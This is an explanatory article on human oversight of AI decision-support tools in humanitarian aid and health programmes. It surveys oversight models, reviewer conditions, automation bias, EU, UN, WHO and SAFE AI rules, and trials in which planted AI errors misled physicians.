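# Human oversight of AI decision support in humanitarian aid and public health programmes

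## What does human oversight of an AI tool mean in aid and health work?

Human oversight of an AI system means monitoring what it produces, judging whether it is right, and stepping in when it is wrong. Aid agencies and health programmes often promise it because they use AI tools to help decide who gets a diagnosis, a warning or a cash transfer, and a wrong output can deprive someone of treatment or food. The tool usually produces a score, an alert, a summary or a recommendation, and a member of staff formally makes the decision. This arrangement is called AI decision support. According to the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's May 2026 practical guide, *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector*, 75% of humanitarian practitioners regularly use AI tools for work, but fewer than a quarter of organisations have a formal AI policy.

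Penda Health, a primary care provider in Kenya, gives clinicians AI Consult, a tool that uses a large language model to comment on patient visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a screen that shows green when no action is needed, yellow for advice, and red when the clinician must review the comment before continuing. Suppose a clinician has examined a feverish child, entered a diagnosis and a prescription, and sees red. She can check the alert against the child's condition, order a test or ask a colleague, and then change the treatment or keep it.

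The clinician is only one of the people who can intervene. Before the visit, someone chose the tool and decided what would turn the screen red. Afterwards, a senior clinician can audit a sample of visits, as Penda did with 100 randomly selected cases during early use of its first version, and managers can change the alerts or switch them off. The child's mother can object if she knows that software played a part. A green screen matters as much as a red one, because nothing obliges the clinician to look again if the child has meningitis and the screen stays green.

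Most of the tools in aid and health programmes fall into six kinds, several of which Spencer (2024), in *Humanitarian AI revisited*, surveyed:

- Clinical advice: software comments on a diagnosis or treatment plan.
- Image reading: a model screens medical images for diseases such as tuberculosis or malaria.
- Crisis summaries: a language model condenses field reports and news into a briefing.
- Outbreak detection: a model looks for early signs of an epidemic or predicts where it will spread.
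- Chatbots: a program answers people's questions about health, legal rights or where to find services.
- Eligibility scores: a formula ranks households for assistance. One common type, the proxy means test, estimates poverty from traits an interviewer can observe, such as the material of the roof.

A proxy means test can be plain arithmetic with no machine learning, but it raises the same oversight problem as an AI tool. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, treats rule-based systems and AI together in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

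### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Human-in-the-loop oversight means a person must review each output before it takes effect. In human-on-the-loop oversight, the system acts while a person monitors it and can intervene. Human-in-command oversight means having authority over the system as a whole, to decide whether to use it, for what purpose, and when to stop.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, illustrate the difference with clinical trials. A researcher who confirms the AI's choice of trial participants is in the loop. A safety team is on the loop if software processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself and sends the team those it cannot handle. Their example of human-in-command is less helpful because it describes in-the-loop review, in which a researcher approves, changes or rejects the AI's recommendations.

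Others use "human in the loop" even more loosely. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy includes guiding, improving, validating and overriding an output, and describes a continuous cycle instead of one checkpoint. Machine-learning researchers even use the phrase for people who label training data. So a donor or a refugee who hears that a programme "keeps a human in the loop" learns very little until the programme says who that person is, when they check the output, and what they can change.

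Each arrangement has a different weakness. Reviewing every case gives the most control, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that reviewers start approving cases without proper scrutiny as volume grows. On-the-loop monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades. Managers who look only at aggregate performance are slow to notice harm to individuals. The same work recommends combining the arrangements according to the stakes, with case-by-case review for decisions above a set value or about vulnerable people.

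*AllotNet* (2026) proposes a model for allocating humanitarian aid that can build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". The rule is meant to prevent exclusion error, the omission of a household that meets the criteria for help. However, households low in the queue can still get nothing, without anyone having rejected them, if the money runs out before their turn.

Formally including a person in a decision does not guarantee that the person makes it either. From 2017, police officers in Durham, England, used a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the score. The EDPS advises that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the deployer (the organisation using the system) should presume that it is running an automated system and oversee it accordingly.

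### The user and the overseer

Using an AI tool and overseeing it are different roles. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot for mental health support. The patient is the user, and the overseers are staff who monitor the conversations for danger, such as talk of suicide.

In a hospital, some members of a profession may use an AI tool while others oversee it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that marks possible bleeding on head CT scans. Radiologists and emergency clinicians use its flags to reach a diagnosis, a senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, the gradual change in a model's performance over time. A radiologist can override one output, a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead can suspend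 it. The wider powers matter because some faults can't be seen in a single case. For example, a doctor on shift who sees one missed bleed can't tell from it that the tool misses bleeds mostly in elderly patients.

Gaube and colleagues treat user and overseer as roles, so one person can hold both. In a small clinic one person probably does, and the roles conflict because a full waiting room puts pressure on that person to work quickly, while overseeing the tool requires them to doubt its output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the same overlap among people who use AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. The user approves one request after another while pursuing their own goal, and eventually stops reading what they approve.

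### What a reviewer needs

Oversight is meaningful when the overseer has the knowledge, information, time and authority to detect a wrong output and change the result. In the most developed account of these conditions, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective overseer needs four things: causal power (the ability to make a difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions. In a clinic or an aid office, meeting these requirements depends on fairly ordinary working conditions.

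**Understanding.** The reviewer has to know the tool's weaknesses and the place it is describing. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy points out that a figure that looks normal in one district can signal a crisis in another. A sanitation officer, a protection specialist and a data analyst will each catch different errors. Extra time doesn't help a reviewer who lacks this knowledge. An editor at headquarters can spend an afternoon on a displacement summary, fix the grammar, and still miss that the district name is wrong.

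A reviewer needs **independent information**, meaning something to check the output against that did not come from the tool, such as the patient, a laboratory result or a visit to the household. A caseworker who sees only the eligibility score and the data behind it can check the calculation but cannot find out that the family's roof blew off last month. Sterz and colleagues note that people who see a score first selectively notice facts that fit it, which is a reason to have reviewers form a view before they see the output. The tool's own explanation is a weak substitute for independent information. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task unaided.

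**Reviewers need time and attention.** A reviewer with a few seconds per alert cannot learn enough to disagree. An hour may not help a reviewer who has not slept, which is why Sterz and colleagues list self-control separately from time. They also count work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders as a threat to self-control. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during oversight, and rest periods for staff who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. Few rural clinics could probably manage all of this. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy claims that checking always takes less time than is lost by acting on a flawed finding. That claim is too strong, because staff also have to check the correct outputs, and Kandikatla and Radeljić point out that delay can itself do harm in a medical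 emergency.

**Authority.** In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Staff who have formal authority to override a system may also not use it if they fear the consequences should the system turn out to be right.

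Both the Humanitarian Leadership Academy and EDPS want organisations to record every override, because the records show where a tool performs badly. But Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who must file a report after an override may accept the output if they think they have no good explanation for overriding it. Recording probably has to be nearly effortless and free of blame if organisations are to collect these records without discouraging overrides.

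Human oversight can fail because of the overseer's motives. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseer of a university admissions system who strikes out highly ranked applicants of colour. An official with a grudge could remove refugee households from a list in the same way, even with plenty of knowledge, time and authority. Poor incentives are a more common problem, such as a productivity target that rewards staff for accepting outputs quickly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers may be unable to stop ill intent, but that satisfying, well-designed work could make good intentions more likely.

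The conditions affect who can be blamed as well as how well oversight works. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three (power, knowledge and self-control) together make a person morally responsible. On this view, a nurse who cannot see the patient's file or change the output is not responsible for the error, even if a form names them as accountable. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's recommendation that every AI-informed decision have a named accountable human is sound only if the organisation also equips that person for the role. Otherwise, the person takes the blame for errors they could not prevent, which researchers call a moral crumple zone.

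All this is based on conceptual analysis and on psychology research from other settings, not on trials in refugee camps. Sterz and colleagues also do not say how much of each condition is enough.

### Trusting too much and trusting too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms. In the first, which researchers call an error of commission, people act on wrong advice, as when a clinician changes a correct prescription because of a mistaken alert. In the second, an error of omission, they overlook problems that the system failed to flag, as when a clinician relaxes because the tool shows no warning and misses a case of meningitis.

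Sterz and colleagues observe that when a tool is nearly always right, it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere, and that long runs without a bad consequence teach people to be careless. A better tool can therefore get less careful review, even from people who aren't lazy. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites some research in which hurried people relied on automation more and some in which they relied on it less.

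Researchers can measure errors of commission by recording a person's judgement, showing them the AI's advice, and counting how often wrong advice leads them to change a correct judgement. This count excludes errors of omission, so a reviewer with a low count may still be prone to automation bias.

Under-reliance, the opposite fault, means rejecting a correct output. False alarms often cause it. A health worker who has chased ten false outbreak alerts may well ignore the eleventh, and Penda's developers worried about such alert fatigue when they redesigned AI Consult. In its guide, the Humanitarian Leadership Academy tells teams to question AI outputs and to make challenging them the norm, but does not mention the downside of challenging correct ones.

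### When a reviewer adds errors

That cost is easy to calculate. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. Reviewers correct a share *d* of those errors, and they wrongly override a share *w* of the correct outputs. The error rate after review is:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w

The first term is the AI's errors that reviewers missed, and the second is the errors that reviewers introduced. An example with 1,000 cases, *e* at 5% and *w* at 3% can compare a reviewer who catches 40% of the AI's errors with one who catches 80%. These numbers are invented for illustration.

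| Per 1,000 cases | No review | Reviewer catches 40% | Reviewer catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors that remain | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | 0 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 50 | about 58 | about 38 |

The weaker reviewer increases the number of errors, despite rejecting only 3% of correct outputs. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so review reduces errors only when *d*, the share of wrong outputs caught, is more than 19 times *w*, the share of correct outputs rejected. At a *w* of 3%, the reviewer has to catch more than 57% of the AI's mistakes to reduce errors.

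As tools improve, it becomes harder for a reviewer to correct more errors than they introduce. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, even a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors must wrongly override fewer than about 0.8% of the correct outputs. With a poor tool that errs in 20% of cases, the weaker reviewer from the table looks useful, cutting errors from 200 to 144 per 1,000 cases. But a programme that makes 144 wrong decisions in 1,000 is still a bad one, and the EDPS holds that a system needing frequent human intervention should not go into production until someone has fixed it.

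Telling reviewers to be more suspicious does not solve the problem, because it raises both *d* and *w*. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, the task of picking out a true signal from noise. In such tasks, a lower threshold for raising an alarm catches more real errors but also produces more false alarms. To raise *d* alone, a reviewer needs better evidence about the case, which independent information can provide.

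A manager also cannot judge the quality of oversight from the number of overrides. The weaker reviewer in the table overrides about 48 outputs per 1,000, and the AI makes 50 errors per 1,000. Only 20 of those overrides are right, but on a dashboard the two totals would seem to match almost perfectly.

The formula compares the AI plus a reviewer with the AI alone, so an organisation deciding whether to use the tool at all also needs the error rate of its staff working unaided. The formula also counts every error equally, which few aid workers would accept. Suppose all 50 of the AI's errors were refusals of eligible households, and all the reviewer's wrong overrides gave aid to ineligible ones. The weaker reviewer would then cut the number of eligible households left without help from 50 to 30, but about 28 ineligible households would receive aid. Total errors would rise to about 58, and an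 agency might still reasonably want that reviewer.

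## Which rules require human oversight, and what do they ask for?

An agency cannot always choose how much human review to do. If a French charity, a private clinic in Kenya and the World Food Programme (WFP) ranked the same households with the same formula, they would be subject to quite different rules. European regulators can investigate the charity and Kenyan regulators the clinic, while WFP, as a UN body, answers mainly to its governing board and donors.

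### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) is the most detailed binding law on the subject. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, and it divides them between the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer. Article 14 is about design, so it mostly binds the provider. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

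- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". For an eligibility score, they might mean a screen that shows which traits lowered a family's score and a control that lets the caseworker set the score aside. But Article 14 does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch. Its duty on automation bias is especially weak because it requires only awareness, and a caseworker who has learned about the bias in training may still accept every score.

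The Act's strictest oversight rule covers remote biometric identification, which is recognising people without their active involvement, for example from a camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. However, under the European Commission text, EU or national law can waive this rule if lawmakers consider it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which include some of the places where refugees are most likely to encounter such a system.

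Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", in the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. The list does not mention time. A regulator could interpret "support" to include it, but the same article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so an agency that gives its reviewer thirty seconds per household could at least argue that it complies.

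Deployers have other duties that help oversight indirectly. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers must tell staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and public authorities must register their use. Deployers must also tell people when such a system plays a part in decisions about them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. INNOQ's *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* states that they must keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the logs record the time of each approval, an auditor could see, for example, that one caseworker accepted 300 scores in an afternoon.

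National market surveillance authorities enforce these rules. They can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching its deployer duties. Each country decides whether, and to what extent, to fine public bodies.

### When the Act covers an aid organisation

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance and services, including healthcare. *AllotNet* interprets this to mean that a charity running a tool on its own caseload is clearly covered only when it acts for a public authority.

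Point 5(a) would apply to a German charity that assesses families for housing support under a contract with a city, because the charity is acting for the city. It probably would not apply if the same charity ranked households in Chad for cash aid funded by private donors. Most aid work falls between these two cases. A government grant alone may not be enough to make a charity's work "on behalf of" that government, and this will remain uncertain until regulators or courts decide a case.

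Point 5(d) has no such limit. It covers emergency patient triage (sorting patients by urgency) and the dispatch of emergency services, whoever runs them. A field hospital's triage tool could therefore come under the Act even if the same organisation's food distribution tool does not. Diagnostic software usually comes under the Act through Annex I, which lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices.

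Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but never a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically evaluates their personal traits. A score that predicts a family's poverty from its roof and number of children looks very much like profiling, so an organisation probably could not use the exemption for it, even if the score only prepares a decision for a human.

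Three other points matter for aid organisations:

- The Act applies to deployers established in the EU, so on its wording it can follow a Paris-based charity into Chad. A separate Chadian organisation that uses the tool only in Chad is outside it.
- Open-source software is no way out. The exemption for free and open-source systems, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not extend to systems that someone puts into service as high-risk.
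- A charity that builds its own tool and uses it under its own name is a provider as well as a deployer, and has to meet Article 14 itself.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Annex III rules were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments passed that year, postponed them. The Annex III rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 and the Annex I rules from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

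### The GDPR and decisions with no human in them

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing food assistance would almost certainly count as such an effect. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for sensitive data, such as health records.

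Consent is a weak basis in aid work. A mother who needs the cash can hardly refuse the algorithm that allocates it.

Article 22 applies only to decisions that are *solely* automated, which gives organisations an incentive to add a reviewer to avoid it. Under the AI Act, by contrast, adding a reviewer does not take an eligibility score out of the high-risk category. European data protection authorities wrote in joint guidelines finalised in 2018 that token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also want organisations to record in their data protection impact assessment how far a human takes part and at what stage.

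In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that produced credit scores for banks, which then decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The case concerned credit and two separate companies, but the reasoning would fit an aid consortium in which one agency scores households and its partners nearly always follow the ranking.

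The GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU wherever they process data, so it covers a Danish charity that keeps its refugee records in Uganda. National data protection authorities can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover. For European charities, the GDPR is the main enforceable check on automated decisions until the AI Act's high-risk rules begin to apply.

### A national health regulator: India

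Most health programmes that use AI outside Europe fall under the host country's law. India, which has large public programmes against tuberculosis and other diseases, treats software meant for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device. Its regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation, sorts devices into four classes by risk. A device's licence covers the product and its manufacturer or importer, but not who in a clinic reads the output or how many X-rays that person reviews in an hour.

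For those questions a programme has to turn to the *Ethical Guidelines for Application of Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Research and Healthcare* (2023), from the Indian Council of Medical Research, the government's medical research body. The guidelines favour a human-in-the-loop model in which health professionals supervise the tool and make the decisions about each patient. They are guidance, and a clinic that ignores them does not lose its licence. The council has little power over clinicians or devices, although the regulator does have power over devices.

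### UN agencies and the Red Cross

Under a 1946 convention, the UN is immune from every form of legal process unless it waives that immunity. A family that loses food because of a faulty WFP score cannot normally sue WFP in a local court, and a European privacy regulator cannot fine it. The internal rules of UN agencies may therefore be the only ones protecting the people they serve. A charity that distributes food under contract with WFP does not share this immunity and keeps its own legal duties.

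In 2022, the heads of UN organisations endorsed the *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United Nations System*, which commit their organisations to guarantee human oversight. Staff must be able to decide whether and when to use a system, and to override it. As a rule, organisations should not cede life-and-death decisions or other decisions that affect fundamental rights to AI. The principles cover UNHCR (the UN refugee agency), WFP (the World Food Programme) and OCHA (the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid). But they are so broad that a country office cannot tell from them whether an official who approves 400 scores a day is exercising oversight or has ceded the decision.

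The agencies' more detailed rules mostly concern data. OCHA's Data Responsibility Guidelines cover how staff collect, store and share information. UNHCR and WFP have data protection policies that let people see and correct their records. This helps when a record is wrong, for example because it lists livestock that has died, but it helps much less when the record is accurate and the formula applied to it is wrong.

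The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is not part of the UN, but agreements with governments give it immunities similar to the UN's. In its position paper on AI in armed conflict, the ICRC calls for human control and judgement in decisions with serious consequences for people's lives. It wrote the paper largely with warring parties in mind, but the reasoning also applies reasonably well to decisions about who receives medical care.

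In all these organisations enforcement is internal, through managers, auditors and governing bodies. Donors can add pressure by attaching conditions to their money.

### WHO's guidance on health

The World Health Organization's (WHO) advice on AI is not binding on ministries or companies, but many health ministries consult it when they write their own rules. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021) sets out six principles, including one on autonomy, which says people should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. WHO also recommends "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians evaluate a tool during development and use, and people supervise at set points before and after the algorithm. This is broader than having a doctor approve an output, because it gives people a say while the tool can still be changed.

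In 2024 WHO published separate guidance on large multimodal models, which accept and produce several kinds of data, such as text and images. The guidance lists automation bias as a risk for both clinicians and patients. It also recommends that governments require independent post-release audits of models in large-scale use, with published results broken down by type of user, such as by age or disability. Such audits can find faults that do not show in a single case.

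### SAFE AI

McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve, in *The governance gap in humanitarian AI*, argued in March 2026 that no governance exists for AI across the humanitarian sector as a whole, and that single agencies' policies cannot fill the gap. Two months later came a proposal to fill it, the Standards and Assurance Framework for Ethical AI, or SAFE AI. The UK government funded it, and its developers were the CDAC Network (an alliance that works on communication in crises), the Alan Turing Institute and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory. McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI*, set out three tiers of risk:

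| Tier | Kind of use | Typical time to complete | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, baseline | Advisory, easily reversed, mostly internal | 1 to 2 days | Short impact assessment and a brief public record |
| 2, enhanced | Shapes targeting or operations, with human oversight | 1 to 2 weeks | Full assessment, full record and technical assurance |
| 3, high-risk | Directly affects access to aid, protection or information | Varies, ongoing | All of the above, mandatory co-design with communities, and probably independent specialists |

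Organisations choose their own tier, and a busy team has reason to prefer two days of work to two weeks. McElhinney and colleagues tell teams to pick the higher tier when in doubt. Even so, a team could assign Tier 1 to a tool that summarises field reports, on the grounds that it is internal and advisory, and a manager could then use the summaries to decide which district gets food.

Each system needs a named senior responsible owner with authority to pause, change or withdraw it. The team that builds the system may not approve its deployment, but an existing risk committee or ethics board can. Before approval, the organisation must write down what counts as acceptable performance, because without that baseline nobody could show later that the tool had got worse.

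Organisations also need an incident protocol before any Tier 2 or Tier 3 system goes live. It must set out what counts as an incident, who identifies and escalates incidents, what triggers a pause, and how the organisation will notify and support affected people and document the event. An output that staff acted on and later found to be materially wrong counts as an incident if it had real consequences for people. The tool's error must be reported even if a caseworker approved the output. McElhinney and colleagues warn that a long period with no recorded incidents may mean that reporting is not working.

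After launch, heavily used or community-facing systems in Tiers 2 and 3 need a formal reassessment at least every three months, and less-used internal systems in Tier 1 need one at least every six months. Generative tools in any tier need a monthly review of their outputs. Each reassessment ends in one of five decisions: continue, adjust how staff use the system, escalate to the supplier, pause, or withdraw. The framework also lists problems that should rule out using AI unless the organisation can fix them, such as having no clearly accountable person or no way for people to challenge a harmful decision.

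SAFE AI sets out requirements, but the framework and its companion volume, *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), both state that it creates no binding obligations and confers no certification. McElhinney and colleagues argue that it differs from self-assessment because outsiders set the standard and could inspect the evidence. At present, though, organisations monitor themselves and approve their own systems. An independent audit body is planned for a second phase, which still depends on investment.

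Contracts could make parts of the framework binding sooner. McElhinney and colleagues want agencies to secure a right to audit before they sign with a supplier, and donors to make the framework a condition of funding. They also note that pooled funds, which often pay for the work closest to affected communities, currently have no conditions on AI governance.

### How the texts compare

| Text | Competence | Time | Authority | Records | Testing |
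|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Competence and training | No minimum | Override, reverse or stop | Logs for six months or more | The system, not the reviewer |
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Enough to change the decision | No minimum | Change the decision | Degree of human involvement | None specified |
| UN principles | Ability to oversee, undefined | No minimum | Decline to use, or override | General duty of accountability | No test of reviewers |
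| WHO guidance | Training for health workers | No minimum | Control of medical decisions | Published audits | Independent audits of widely used models |
| SAFE AI | AI training suited to each role | Staff time in the budget, none set per case | Override, pause or withdraw | Public record and incident log | The system before launch and at intervals |

The texts are most consistent on authority, and nearly all of them give someone the power to override the system. This is also the cheapest condition to meet, since it takes only a sentence in a job description. Giving staff time to review cases means paying salaries, and none of the five texts sets a minimum time per case. The EDPS checklist is more specific about time than any of them because it includes a maximum workload per shift.

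The lack of testing requirements is the more serious gap. A deployer could comply with every rule in the table without learning whether its reviewers catch wrong outputs. SAFE AI comes closest to requiring such a test, because it asks for evidence that oversight works in practice. But McElhinney and colleagues suggest to donors that this evidence could include caseworkers "are applying overrides". As in the earlier example, overrides alone do not show that review reduces errors. The same guidance lists consistent override rates as a possible sign of harm, so a steady 5% rate would give a donor little idea whether oversight is working.

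### Ben Green's case against oversight mandates

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that a human keep discretion, and others require the human's involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that these policies have a more basic problem than missing details, because people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. They defer to algorithms and override them at the wrong times. He also argues that a safeguard that doesn't work, but that everyone believes in, makes a faulty tool look acceptable. The agency and the vendor can both defend a bad eligibility score by pointing to the caseworker, and nobody has to justify using the score in the first place.

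Green would keep humans involved but shift the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and could reject it.

One reply to Green is that oversight fails under bad conditions but could succeed under better ones. Sterz and colleagues' account of what an overseer needs supports this view, and a law that required those conditions would be harder to satisfy with a token reviewer. But much of Green's point still holds, because someone would have to show that those conditions make oversight work.

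Defenders of the AI Act can fairly say that it does not substitute human oversight for scrutiny of the tool, because Article 14 aims oversight particularly at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, which include risk management and accuracy. This defence is weaker in practice because the Act lets providers of most Annex III systems, including eligibility scores, assess their own compliance, so a caseworker may be the first person outside the company to examine the tool closely.

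Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), question whether human oversight should be measured by the errors it catches. A human can also slow a process down, keep a service running when the software fails, or preserve someone's dignity by treating them as more than a file. The three scholars want lawmakers to state which of these jobs the human is meant to do. This is a useful correction, and a refugee may reasonably prefer to hear bad news from a person. But aid agencies usually promise a human check as protection against wrong decisions, and a kind explanation does not restore aid to a family that the formula wrongly left out.

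Green's critique seems right about any mandate that requires a reviewer but no evidence of what the reviewer achieves, which describes most of the texts above. His remedy is harder to apply to aid. He wrote about governments, whose citizens can vote them out or campaign against a tool. Refugees don't elect the agency that ranks them or the foreign governments that are usually its main donors. SAFE AI tries to make up for this by giving communities a say in whether a system goes ahead or stops, but the agency decides how much say they get.

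## Do trained reviewers notice when the AI is wrong?

In controlled experiments, trained reviewers miss many of an AI tool's errors. The researchers can count the missed errors because they know which outputs are wrong, often having planted the errors themselves. These experiments therefore supply some of the evidence Ben Green wants institutions to produce. A clinic seldom knows which of its own tool's outputs are wrong, so it cannot count the errors its staff let through.

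### Planted errors in Pakistan

Between June and August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. The researchers describe it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual reference sources, and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

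Half the physicians received recommendations without planted errors, and the other half received recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the researchers intended the errors to be subtle but clinically significant, and expected that trained doctors could identify them.

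The main score covered more than the final diagnosis. Under the scheme in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for their top choice, and for sensible next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had seen the errors. The preprint gives these averages:

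| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The 14-point difference probably understates the damage from each error, because only three of the second group's six cases contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the cases with errors averaged about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the average also includes physicians who never saw the errors.

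No clinic would knowingly keep a tool that was wrong in half its cases, so the trial shows that bad advice can mislead physicians, but not how often it would do so at work. The trial also had no group working without AI. Physicians given flawed advice did worse than those given clean advice, but they may still have done better than they would have with no advice.

An earlier trial by the same team makes that quite plausible. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians completed up to six written cases each. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The two trials' scores are not directly comparable, but with a gain that large, a tool could make a fair number of errors before doing more harm than good.

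### What the trials show about training

The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points to the planted errors instead of 14, which would mean the course helped a lot. They might also have lost 14 or fewer, if the course made its graduates more comfortable relying on ChatGPT. The trial does show that wrong advice still lowered scores after 20 hours of training that included instruction in evaluating AI output.

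Measuring the effect of training would take four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each given either error-free or flawed advice. Researchers would measure how much the errors lowered scores among trained and untrained physicians, and the difference between the two drops would be the protection that training gives. They would also need to check that training had not simply made physicians suspicious of all advice, which would lower their scores when the advice was error-free.

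The earlier Pakistan trial also did not test the effect of training. It compared physicians who had access to a language model with physicians who did not, and both groups had received AI education. The results therefore cannot show whether that education was needed, although the abstract concludes that they underscore the need for it.

The trial in Pakistan also revealed under-reliance. The language model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who had access to it, so they must have left some of its good advice unused. In an American trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Access to a model helped physicians much more in Pakistan, but the trials can't show whether training was the reason, because their participants differed and neither trial withheld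 training from one group to test its effect.

Reviewers may not know when an AI has misled them, which would make training harder. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Students whose accuracy stayed the same rated the AI as less influential than either of these groups did. The students could apparently tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Managers who ask staff whether the tool has ever misled them therefore can't rely much on the answer.

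### How far experience protects

Before language models reached clinics, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists on mammograms. The radiologists assigned each image a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions, making the first 10 correct to establish trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

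Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, used a similar method in Sweden. The 259 participants were general practitioners, doctors training in general practice, and medical students. They viewed 21 photographs of children's eardrums for 30 seconds each and classified each one as a normal ear, fluid behind the eardrum, or acute infection. They then saw the same images in a different order with probability scores from an invented AI, which gave the highest score to a wrong diagnosis for 3 of the 21.

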